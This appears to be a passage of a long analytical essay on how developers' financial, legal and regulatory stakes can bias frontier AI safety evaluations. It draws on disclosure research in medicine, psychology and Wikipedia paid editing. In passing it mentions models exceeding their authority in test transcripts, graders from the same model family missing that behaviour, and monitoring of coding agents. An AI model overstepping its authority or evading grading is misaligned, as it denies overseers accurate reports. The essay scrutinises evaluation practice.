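The same rule protects people who conceal payment. The page on the Wiki-PR investigation was thousands of words long but didn't name a culprit, and the administrators Owens interviewed refused to speculate. Owens, as a journalist, was free to ask the companies directly. The protection has had limits. The older version of the sock puppetry policy allowed editors to expose an abuser's accounts and internet addresses, and potentially personal information that would help prevent further abuse. But that exception applies only to editors caught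 running several accounts, so someone who conceals payment behind a single account stays anonymous.

A frontier developer has no comparable claim to anonymity, though an employee who grades its tests might.

### Why nobody knows how much is concealed

The number of editors with undeclared interests whom volunteers catch depends on how many there are and how likely each is to be caught. If volunteers catch 400 in a year, they may have found 80% of 500 or 4% of 10,000. A rise in the number caught may mean that more editors are hiding their interests, or only that more people are looking for them.

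The known cases are also a poor sample. In *Paid editing with political connections*, Smallbones (2020) investigated a firm that used twelve sockpuppets and had worked for a charity caught up in an ethics inquiry into Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. The firm would probably have escaped notice had it not made two seemingly minor editing mistakes. Firms that make no such mistakes don't appear in the record, so volunteers know most about the careless ones. DocTree's description of the Wiki-PR accounts as "just the tip of the iceberg" was therefore a guess, though one based on experience.

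In principle, two separate searches could be used to estimate the total number of concealed editors. If each finds 100 and 20 names appear on both lists, this suggests that each search found about a fifth of all concealed editors, for a total of around 500. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that every individual is equally easy to find, but careless editors are easier to find than careful ones. Both searches would tend to find the same careless people, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

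Bilby's Upwork count at least gives a rate of disclosure, but it covers only freelancers who advertise in public. Those who find clients privately may behave differently.

### Declarations on other platforms

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has a simpler rule. *How to not be a spammer*, a help page from the network's best-known site, Stack Overflow, requires people who mention their own product or website to disclose the connection in the post itself. Readers therefore see the disclosure next to the recommendation, while on Wikipedia they would have to open the talk page. Each post also keeps its author's name, so readers know whose interest is relevant. Users enforce the rule by voting down posts that look like advertising or flagging them as spam.

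The Stack Exchange rule requires disclosure only when users mention their own product. An engineer who criticises a competitor's database without naming her own company's therefore has nothing to disclose, although she has the same stake as if she had praised her company's database. AI developers could exploit a similar gap by publishing unflattering tests of their rivals' models.

Consumer law requires people to disclose paid endorsements on social media. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, expects a reviewer who praises a hotel after receiving money or a free stay to disclose the payment or stay to viewers.

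Consumer authorities from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers for compliance with disclosure rules. The European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024) reported that 97% had published commercial content but only about 20% systematically disclosed it. The rest may have disclosed some of it, since an influencer who labelled nine advertisements and forgot the tenth would presumably not count as systematic. The authorities also chose whom to check, so their sample may not represent influencers in general.

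Even the influencers who disclosed often did it badly. Only 34% made the disclosure visible without a viewer having to scroll or click "read more", according to CDE Almería's summary of the findings, *only 1 in 5 influencers consistently disclose their advertising content*. Some 11% just thanked the brand instead of using the platform's label. Of the 40% who promoted their own products or brands, 60% failed to disclose this consistently or at all. They may have thought viewers already knew, and a developer might say the same about its interest in its own model.

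The regulators identified 358 influencers for further investigation, or 62% of those they had checked. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, national authorities planned to contact them and could then take enforcement action. These influencers were legally required to disclose, and many had a ready-made label for doing so, but most still didn't disclose reliably. This suggests that a clear rule and an easy way to comply are not enough when people expect no one to check.

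The European check produced a percentage because the regulators examined every influencer on a list, whether or not anyone had complained, whereas Wikipedia's investigations begin with a suspicion. The regulators could still have missed a paid recommendation that passed for ordinary enthusiasm, which would have made the influencer look more compliant than they were.

### What made detection possible

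Wikipedia's volunteers could reconstruct years of concealed work because the site had recorded nearly all of it before anyone became suspicious. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the volunteers connected Morning277 with other accounts by comparing editing histories.

Undeclared interests are found only if someone reads the record. Wikipedia has many volunteers willing to spend time checking other people's citations, and they need no permission to start. However, some have interests of their own. Wiki-PR claimed to have administrators on its staff, and volunteers have debated at least twice, without reaching agreement, whether to bar administrators from paid editing. Volunteers also have limited time. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026) points to the strain of policing the site, though paid editing probably accounts for only a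 small part of those bans.

Looking for undeclared interests is worthwhile because sanctions are easy to impose. An administrator can block an account in moments and reverse the block if it was a mistake, so volunteers can act on evidence that might not persuade a court, such as the similar phrasing in the five accounts DocTree reported. Holding back a frontier developer's model is far more expensive, so a regulator would want much better evidence than that.

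## What experiments show about declaring a conflict

Medicine offers the best measurements of how far a stake can shift results, because manufacturers pay for some studies of a product while governments, universities and charities pay for others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons between the two groups, drawing on 75 papers about drugs and medical devices. It was published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence.

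Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if half of the independent studies favored a product, about 64% of the manufacturer's would. Manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach overall conclusions that favored the product. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, an AAFP summary for family doctors, reports that an earlier edition of the review put the first ratio at 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. The estimate has changed little as evidence has accumulated.

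Results on harms would be the closest parallel to a safety evaluation, but only four papers compared them. In those papers, manufacturers' studies were 1.37 times as likely as others to give a reassuring answer. The interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they may have been less likely than others to do so, or nearly three times as likely.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim is stronger than the review's own grades, which were moderate quality for the evidence on whether products work and low quality for the evidence on conclusions. Sponsored trials could also favor sponsors' products without any bias, if manufacturers mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed.

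The reviewers did not find more of the usual trial flaws, such as poor randomisation or patients dropping out, in manufacturers' studies than in others. Blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment, was satisfactory more often in manufacturers' studies. The reviewers concluded that the bias must enter in ways the standard checklist misses. A sponsor can choose a favorable question or compare its drug with a weak alternative and still run a trial without the usual flaws. An AI developer could similarly make its model look safer in a well-run evaluation by giving it few attempts at a dangerous task.

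In manufacturers' studies, the conclusions agreed with the study's own results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Better products alone can hardly explain this difference, because a good drug would produce good results but would not make researchers claim more than the results supported. However, only six papers measured this agreement.

### Advice about a jar of coins

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure helps people correct for a bias like the one in drug trials, and found that it could make matters worse.

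Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon students. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

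Estimators guessed how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average, and they always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. About half of the pairs in these two groups used a form with a statement of how the adviser earned money, in large bold type right under the advice.

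| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undeclared | Adviser gains from high guesses, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

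Declaring the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators' estimates were then about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice was $4 higher. Their errors grew by a statistically significant amount. Their earnings also fell, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Students in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed their guesses towards the correct value. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could therefore end up with a worse guess. When the adviser declared the conflict, the average guess was almost exactly right, but estimators did worse because their individual guesses missed by more in both directions.

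Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may strategically inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the listener, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both reasons.

Estimators may have discounted too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate the US population, gave them a suggested figure that was either 50% too high or 50% too low, and asked similar questions on other topics. They told some students that whoever supplied the figures wanted them to answer too high, and others that the figures were random. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings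 made a significant difference. A reader who knows that a developer chose a reassuring percentage may still start from it when making their own estimate.

### Repeating the result with house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran another experiment to address the problems with their coin-jar experiment. It had 261 participants, and estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh using details such as floor area and location. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. Advisers with a conflict to declare had to write the declaration by hand.

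The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they declared nothing and $255,394 when they declared the conflict. Estimators now discounted the declared advice significantly, which tended to bring them closer to the right price, but the declaration had already made that advice less accurate.

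Sah later repeated the house-price experiment from the 2011 paper. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the replication as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to declare their conflict. But Sah found little or no support for the expected effects on the people they advised, such as higher or less accurate estimates. When she combined her results with the original ones, those people still earned less with disclosure. The evidence that declarations can make advisers more biased is therefore firmer than the evidence on how they affect the people being advised.

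### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all of these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) examined what happens when advisers can turn the conflict down.

Sah and Loewenstein showed each adviser a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. The adviser then sent a recommendation to a partner, who could see only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing within ten of the right number. To check that they could reproduce the earlier result, the researchers first gave 97 advisers no choice about their pay, which was $5 if the partner guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average when they had to declare this arrangement, and 29 too high when they did not.

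Then they let 101 other advisers choose between earning $5 if the partner guessed accurately and $10 if the partner's guess was at least 100 too high. The second option created a conflict, and 63% of advisers chose it without disclosure, compared with 33% with disclosure. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

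Advisers who refused the conflict earned less, an average of $1.79 compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure and 16% when disclosure was compulsory.

Advisers who chose a conflict and declared it did not give significantly more biased advice than those who chose it and did not declare it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may occur only when people can tell themselves they could not avoid the conflict. That is plausible, but only 17 advisers in the dots experiment both accepted the conflict and had to declare it, too few to settle the question.

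A grader at a frontier developer who could sell her shares before an evaluation is in a similar position to the advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict of interest. Her employer cannot avoid its conflict, so the experiments with unavoidable conflicts are a better guide to how it might behave.

### Why other experiments disagree

Some researchers have found that declarations reduce bias even when advisers can't avoid the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised received feedback. Church and Kuang found less bias when those people could punish bad advice. Sah found less bias among advisers who worked under a norm of putting clients first.

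Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to see. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a narrow range that contained the true value. An adviser who gave an estimate outside that range was lying, and the feedback after each round often revealed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, bad advisers always paid the penalty once an investor chose to impose it. In ordinary life, advisers can usually claim that they believed what they said, and often they did.

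Readers should allow for the fact that Cain is defending his own experiments, but Church and Kuang acknowledged the same limitation in their paper. The objection also fits safety evaluations well. A developer that fails to find a dangerous ability can say that the ability was hard to bring out, and outsiders often can't tell whether a more determined tester would have found it. Developers would find it harder to say this if others could repeat the test.

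Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They found that compulsory disclosure could still make the problem worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

In Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), disclosing a conflict sometimes increased advisers' bias and sometimes reduced it. She argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what people in their position normally do. Those who see their work as serving clients become more careful, while those who think everyone looks after themselves become less careful. Cain and Banker reply that in some of her experiments, only the advisers in the medical setting knew for certain that their advice was bad. They argue that when she removed this difference, disclosure reduced deliberate lying but not unintended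 bias.

If Sah is right, the same declaration could affect one developer's testing team differently from another's. A team that regards itself as a check on the company might test more strictly after declaring its stakes, while a team under pressure to meet a launch date might feel that declaring them was enough. None of these experiments involved people who test AI models, so this is a guess.

Four experiments in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* showed that declaring a conflict could lower people's trust in an adviser and damage the relationship between them. Refusing the advice may then look like an accusation, so some people follow it despite their doubts. Cain and Banker note that this pressure eases when people can refuse without the adviser knowing. Someone reading a system card at home can ignore it freely, but an outside evaluator who needs the developer's staff to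 arrange the next visit may find it more awkward to say that the declared interest matters.

### Showing conflicts to peer reviewers

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested how well peer reviewers use declarations at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, a leading journal in its field. Peer reviewers judge research as part of their work, so they ought to make better use of a declaration than students guessing at coins.

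Between June 2014 and January 2018, the journal sent 1,480 papers to reviewers. For each paper, software alternated between reviewers, sending the authors' declarations to one and withholding them from the next. The journal hid the authors' names, so reviewers could not use them to guess at conflicts. Editors did not know about the trial. About 35% of the papers declared a conflict.

Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 5 for how much they wanted the journal to publish it. Papers with declared conflicts scored 2.96 from reviewers who saw the declaration and 2.85 from reviewers who did not. Reviewers who saw the declaration were thus slightly more favorable, but the difference of 0.11 could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26). In an earlier study, the journal's editors typically said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a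 paper.

Many of the declared interests were mild. Of the 525 papers that declared something, only 115 had commercial funding, and a reviewer has little reason to mark down a paper because a government paid for it. But the declaration had no clear effect on scores for the commercially funded papers either. Reviewers who saw it gave those papers an average of 2.88, and the others gave them 2.85. The interval for the difference, from −0.24 to 0.30, is consistent with a small penalty but not with one of 0.4 points.

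Inattention does not explain the result, since 78% of the reviewers who had received a declaration remembered it in a follow-up survey. Reviewers in general thought conflicts were important and strongly believed they could correct for them. Yet 81% of those asked whether the declaration had affected their written comments answered "not at all". The researchers did not analyse the comments themselves, so some reviewers may have examined the methods more closely without changing their scores. The trial also covered only one journal.

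UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), a university announcement of the trial, suggests that reviewers ignored the declarations because they lacked clear guidelines for using them. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid for a study could recommend rejection, study the methods more carefully or ask for another expert. John and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on which of these to do.

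Gekker, Steratore and colleagues took a more optimistic view of disclosure in *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper. They declared that three of them worked for Irregular, the security startup that had tested Meta's Muse model, and that some of their recommendations could expand its market. RAND, a research institute, gave the full disclosure statement to the paper's peer reviewers. Gekker and colleagues justified this by saying that research shows such information "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions", but the statement cited no study.

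According to John and colleagues, most earlier experiments found that clinicians thought research less credible when they saw a declared conflict. But these clinicians knew they were in a study and usually compared several short, fictional abstracts, which made the conflicts stand out. When one group of researchers showed each participant a single abstract, the declaration had no effect. The trial at the emergency medicine journal used real papers and real reviewers, so it is better evidence of what happens in practice.

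RAND's procedure may still be better than the argument for it, because RAND asked reviewers whether anything in the paper's method could systematically favor the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Asking these questions seems sensible, since reviewers then know what to do with the declaration. But reviewers in the journal trial received no such questions, so the trial cannot show whether asking them works.

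### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an argument that people should take an interested party's silence as bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* applies the idea to sales, using a model in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavorable.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot lie. If they all stay silent, readers' best guess for each one is the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 would look better by publishing, so it does, and so does every other developer above 50. Readers now know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, and guess 25. Every developer above 25 then has a reason to publish, and this continues until only a developer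 with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

Voluntary disclosure works only if readers know that every developer has a score, notice which developers haven't published theirs, and draw the right conclusion. Publishing must also have no downside, which is doubtful when the details of a hacking test could help an attacker. Finally, readers must be able to trust what developers publish.

Dropping one of these assumptions changes the outcome considerably. Suppose half of the developers never ran the test, and readers cannot tell which. The silent group now contains untested developers, whose models would score 50 on average, and tested ones that are hiding low scores. If developers hide every score below *c*, the average for the silent group is (50 + *c*²/200) / (1 + *c*/100). A developer should stay silent whenever its score is below that average, so *c* must equal the average, which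 makes it about 41. Any developer with a score under 41 can therefore hide among those that never tested. Readers of a system card are often in this position, because they seldom know which tests, or which runs of a test, a developer has left out. A developer that fears a low score may also prefer not to run the test.

People may be too trusting even when the assumptions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information and a receiver had to act on it. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

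Someone who eats at the same restaurant every week gets this kind of feedback, but a reader of safety evaluations may not, because a dangerous ability that nobody reported may be discovered only years later or never.

Telling people when an adviser has declined to disclose seems to discourage advisers from accepting conflicts. In the experiment with university alumni, Sah and Loewenstein let some advisers decide whether to declare how they earned their money, and told their partners whenever an adviser chose not to. Of these advisers, 23% accepted a conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when there was no disclosure. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A developer could do this in a system card by listing each question about its stakes and marking the ones it declined to answer.

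### How much to discount a result

A reader who has a full and honest declaration still has to decide what to do with it. According to Cain's dissertation, the reader has to estimate whether the conflict influenced the result and by how much, and then correct for it.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test. A neutral tester reports "safe" for 95% of safe models and, by mistake, for 20% of dangerous ones. A tester with a stake reports "safe" for 98% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones.

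Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. The neutral tester passes 760 safe models and 40 dangerous ones, so 5% of the 800 models it passes are dangerous. The interested tester passes 784 safe models and 120 dangerous ones, so about 13% of the 904 models it passes are dangerous. A model that the interested tester reports as safe is therefore more than twice as likely to be dangerous as one that the neutral tester reports as safe.

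The 13% chance of danger assumes that this tester passes 60% of dangerous models. If the tester passed only 30% of them, the chance would be about 7%. At 90%, it would be about 19%, barely below the reader's initial 20%, and the report would be almost worthless. A tester with any of these pass rates could sign the same declaration, so the declaration doesn't show the reader which estimate to use.

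A reader who applies the 13% figure overestimates the danger if the stake had no effect on the tester. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) calls the effect of disclosure on good advice a blind spot in debates about conflicts of interest. A careful tester who declares a stake is trusted less because other testers are biased, and may reasonably resent this.

Whether a reader should discount an interested tester's report also depends on which result it gives. When the interested tester in the example reports "dangerous", the model is dangerous about 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the neutral tester, so a reader has no reason to discount that report.

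The Cochrane ratios from medicine compare how often two groups of studies report favorable results, so they are a poor basis for correcting AI safety evaluations. In the example, the interested tester reports "safe" for 904 models and the neutral one for 800, a ratio of 1.13. That is smaller than the 1.27 found for drug and device studies, yet the interested tester passes three times as many dangerous models. Measuring that difference directly would require knowing which models were dangerous and counting how many of them each tester passed.

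## What developers stand to gain or lose, and what their reports declare

Nobody has measured how often developers pass dangerous models, so readers have to consider whether each stake favours passing a model or failing it. Anthropic's stakes are the easiest to study, because US law requires a company to describe its risks before it sells shares to the public. In October 2026 it filed a 335-page prospectus, with 93 pages on risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's equivalent list took up 38 pages.

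### Release dates and revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers keep using the older models when a launch is late, so a delay costs the company only part of that revenue. If we assume a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $380 million in sales. An unwelcome test result in the week before a launch could cause such a delay.

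Anthropic told investors that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore strain its finances (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the prospectus, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. With that much cash, Anthropic can afford one late launch, though perhaps not a long series of them.

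### Valuation and employees' shares

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. The next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it launched its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to sell its shares to investors. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company said at the release that serious risks from misalignment, meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, remained low. Investors were then considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion discussed earlier that month, and a finding of high risk could have hurt the share sale.

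Employees have a stake in the valuation too. An employee whose shares would be worth $1.1 million at the bottom of that range would have $1.3 million at the top. One person grading transcripts is unlikely to change the valuation that much. But companies often bar employees from selling shares for some months after a listing, so a grader who wanted to sell before an evaluation might not be able to.

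In Mowshowitz's reading, the shares also give Anthropic's founders and employees enough combined power to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board. That would let the people with the most to gain from a launch outvote a body meant to consider more than the share price.

### Thresholds that the developer writes

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the lower of the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not the upper level, which concerns new ones. It reached the second conclusion partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the upper level. Anthropic had to judge how much those weaknesses mattered, and a stricter judge could have reached a different conclusion from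 the same tests.

A developer can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had raised the threshold for its upper level. On his account, a model had previously qualified if it could significantly help attackers, but under the new wording it had to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic called the change a "revision" in its policy but a "clarification" in the system card. If his description is right, "revision" is the honest word, because "clarification" suggests that the threshold has not moved. Anthropic used the newer test for Opus 5.5, arguing that the model's weaknesses limited its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise".

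A developer stands to lose when its model crosses a threshold, because the resulting safeguards also block harmless requests. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) while it worked on reducing the number of legitimate requests they blocked.

Crossing a threshold could once require a developer to halt development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The institute's reviewers rightly criticised this retreat, though a developer has less reason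 to avoid a high score if the score no longer forces it to stop.

### Legal exposure

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims already filed against OpenAI and Google, including one in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.

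The threat of a lawsuit can encourage a developer to test for a danger or discourage it from doing so. If the developer records a danger and releases the model anyway, a future plaintiff can use the record in court. If it never tests for the danger, it avoids creating that record but looks careless. Its lawyers may therefore think it safest to run the test and describe the result vaguely.

Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them, which encourages companies to mention every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, since a company can list many risks in mild language.

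### Rivals and regulators

Developers often publish their rivals' scores next to their own. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software development, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* pointed out that these figures came from Anthropic's own evaluations. A company that tests both models has a reason to work harder at getting good answers out of its own, except in a test for dangerous abilities, where it would have a reason to work harder on the rival's.

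But rivals can't be relied on to expose one another's bad results, because they also share an interest in looking safe. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

Governments can ban a model because of an evaluation result. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had released the model with safeguards. Developers now know that they may lose a product over evidence of strong hacking ability, even if they have tried to contain that ability.

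Testing rules give developers a reason to want results that show they are complying, as well as results that please customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

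### Owning the test or the grader

A developer that pays for a benchmark, a standard set of problems used to compare models, may influence which skills the benchmark covers and may see the problems early. The developer can then train its models on those problems, deliberately or by accident. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred. The developer has a stake in the design even when an outsider runs the final test.

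A developer may also use one of its own models to grade the answers. This is practical because people can't read every transcript when a model produces thousands. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a reasoning model, which reads their full conversations and flags actions that may go against a user's intent. This is day-to-day monitoring, not a published evaluation, but a developer could grade an evaluation the same way.

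Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 100 of 1,000 transcripts. A grader that catches 90 of these gives a reported rate of 9%. A grader from the same family as the tested model may have learned to see some of this behavior as reasonable. If it catches only 60, the reported rate is 6%, without anyone falsifying the results. The developer chose the grader and benefits from the lower rate, so readers need to know which model did the grading.

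### When an alarming result helps

It is tempting to assume that developers always want their models to look safe, but many results have attractions and drawbacks.

| Result | Why a developer might welcome it | Why a developer might fear it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at hacking | Security customers will pay for it | It may trigger safeguards or government restrictions |
| The model is good at AI research | Investors expect faster progress | It may cross a capability threshold |
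| The model misbehaves in a test | Publishing it shows candour and supports calls for regulation | It may delay the launch or help someone suing the company |
| The model refuses many risky requests | Regulators will find it reassuring | Customers with legitimate requests may leave |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying model. According to Goel, Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block most such work. Anthropic therefore gains if tests show that the underlying model is very good at hacking and that Fable's safeguards work. This gives readers reason to ask whether Anthropic exaggerated the model's hacking ability and whether it tested the safeguards hard enough.

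The stakes in AI research are harder to separate. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting its models to improve their successors. Investors who believe in this plan will want evidence that the models are getting close. But Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to AI that greatly speeds up research. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not brought about a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A model that improves quickly but stays below the threshold suits investors without triggering the policy's consequences, so outsiders should check that finding with particular care. METR's later estimate that Anthropic had sped up doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right, because it doesn't show how much of the change was due to AI.

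### What system cards disclose

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so were external, just over two per system card, and the same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards. Some of these evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

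The outside evaluators' money came largely from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This concentration was significantly greater than it would have been if each funder had chosen evaluators at random. Evaluators who look independent of each other may therefore depend on the same funder, and several could lose their income if it changed its priorities, although this doesn't make any one evaluation wrong.

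These figures give a brief test the same weight as one that took months, so the outside evaluators may have done more or less than a third of the actual work. The mapping covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite and funding that somebody disclosed, so hidden payments from developers would make the outside evaluators look more independent than they are. The 68% describes only who ran the tests and doesn't measure whether the results were accurate.

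System cards sometimes mention outside testing prominently. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination" about the model's research abilities. Readers would need the tester's name to look up its funding, but that sentence doesn't give it. Anthropic named METR in the corresponding sentence about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Even when the tester is named, "consistent" can mean anything from a full repeat of the tests to a small check that found no contradiction.

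The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial for the flagship models it graded. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether AI makes people better at causing harm. They are expensive and could produce alarming results, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more to the companies.

Research on a neighbouring subject suggests that stakes affect what developers choose to report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports by developers with 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Interviews found that developers gave low priority to disclosing details such as the origin of their data and the labour behind content moderation unless this helped sell the product or satisfied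 a rule, according to the abstract published by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich. Dangerous capabilities attract more attention from regulators than moderators' working conditions do, so developers may report on those capabilities more fully, but they may also do this to help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind said about their testers

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about any financial or governance ties they had with their outside testers, and about the testers' commercial dependence on them. Five of the nine companies returned the survey.

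OpenAI listed the testers that had no such ties under three headings. CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre), AISI (its British counterpart) and METR appeared under all three. Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio appeared only under "no governance ties". Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which had tried to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did not appear under any heading.

Readers therefore have to infer which ties exist from the ones OpenAI ruled out. They would naturally conclude that OpenAI pays Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio, or that these organizations depend on its business in some other way, but OpenAI didn't state this and gave no amounts. Gray Swan and FAR.AI may have ties of all three kinds, or OpenAI may just have left them out. A list of the ties that do exist would have been more useful without being longer.

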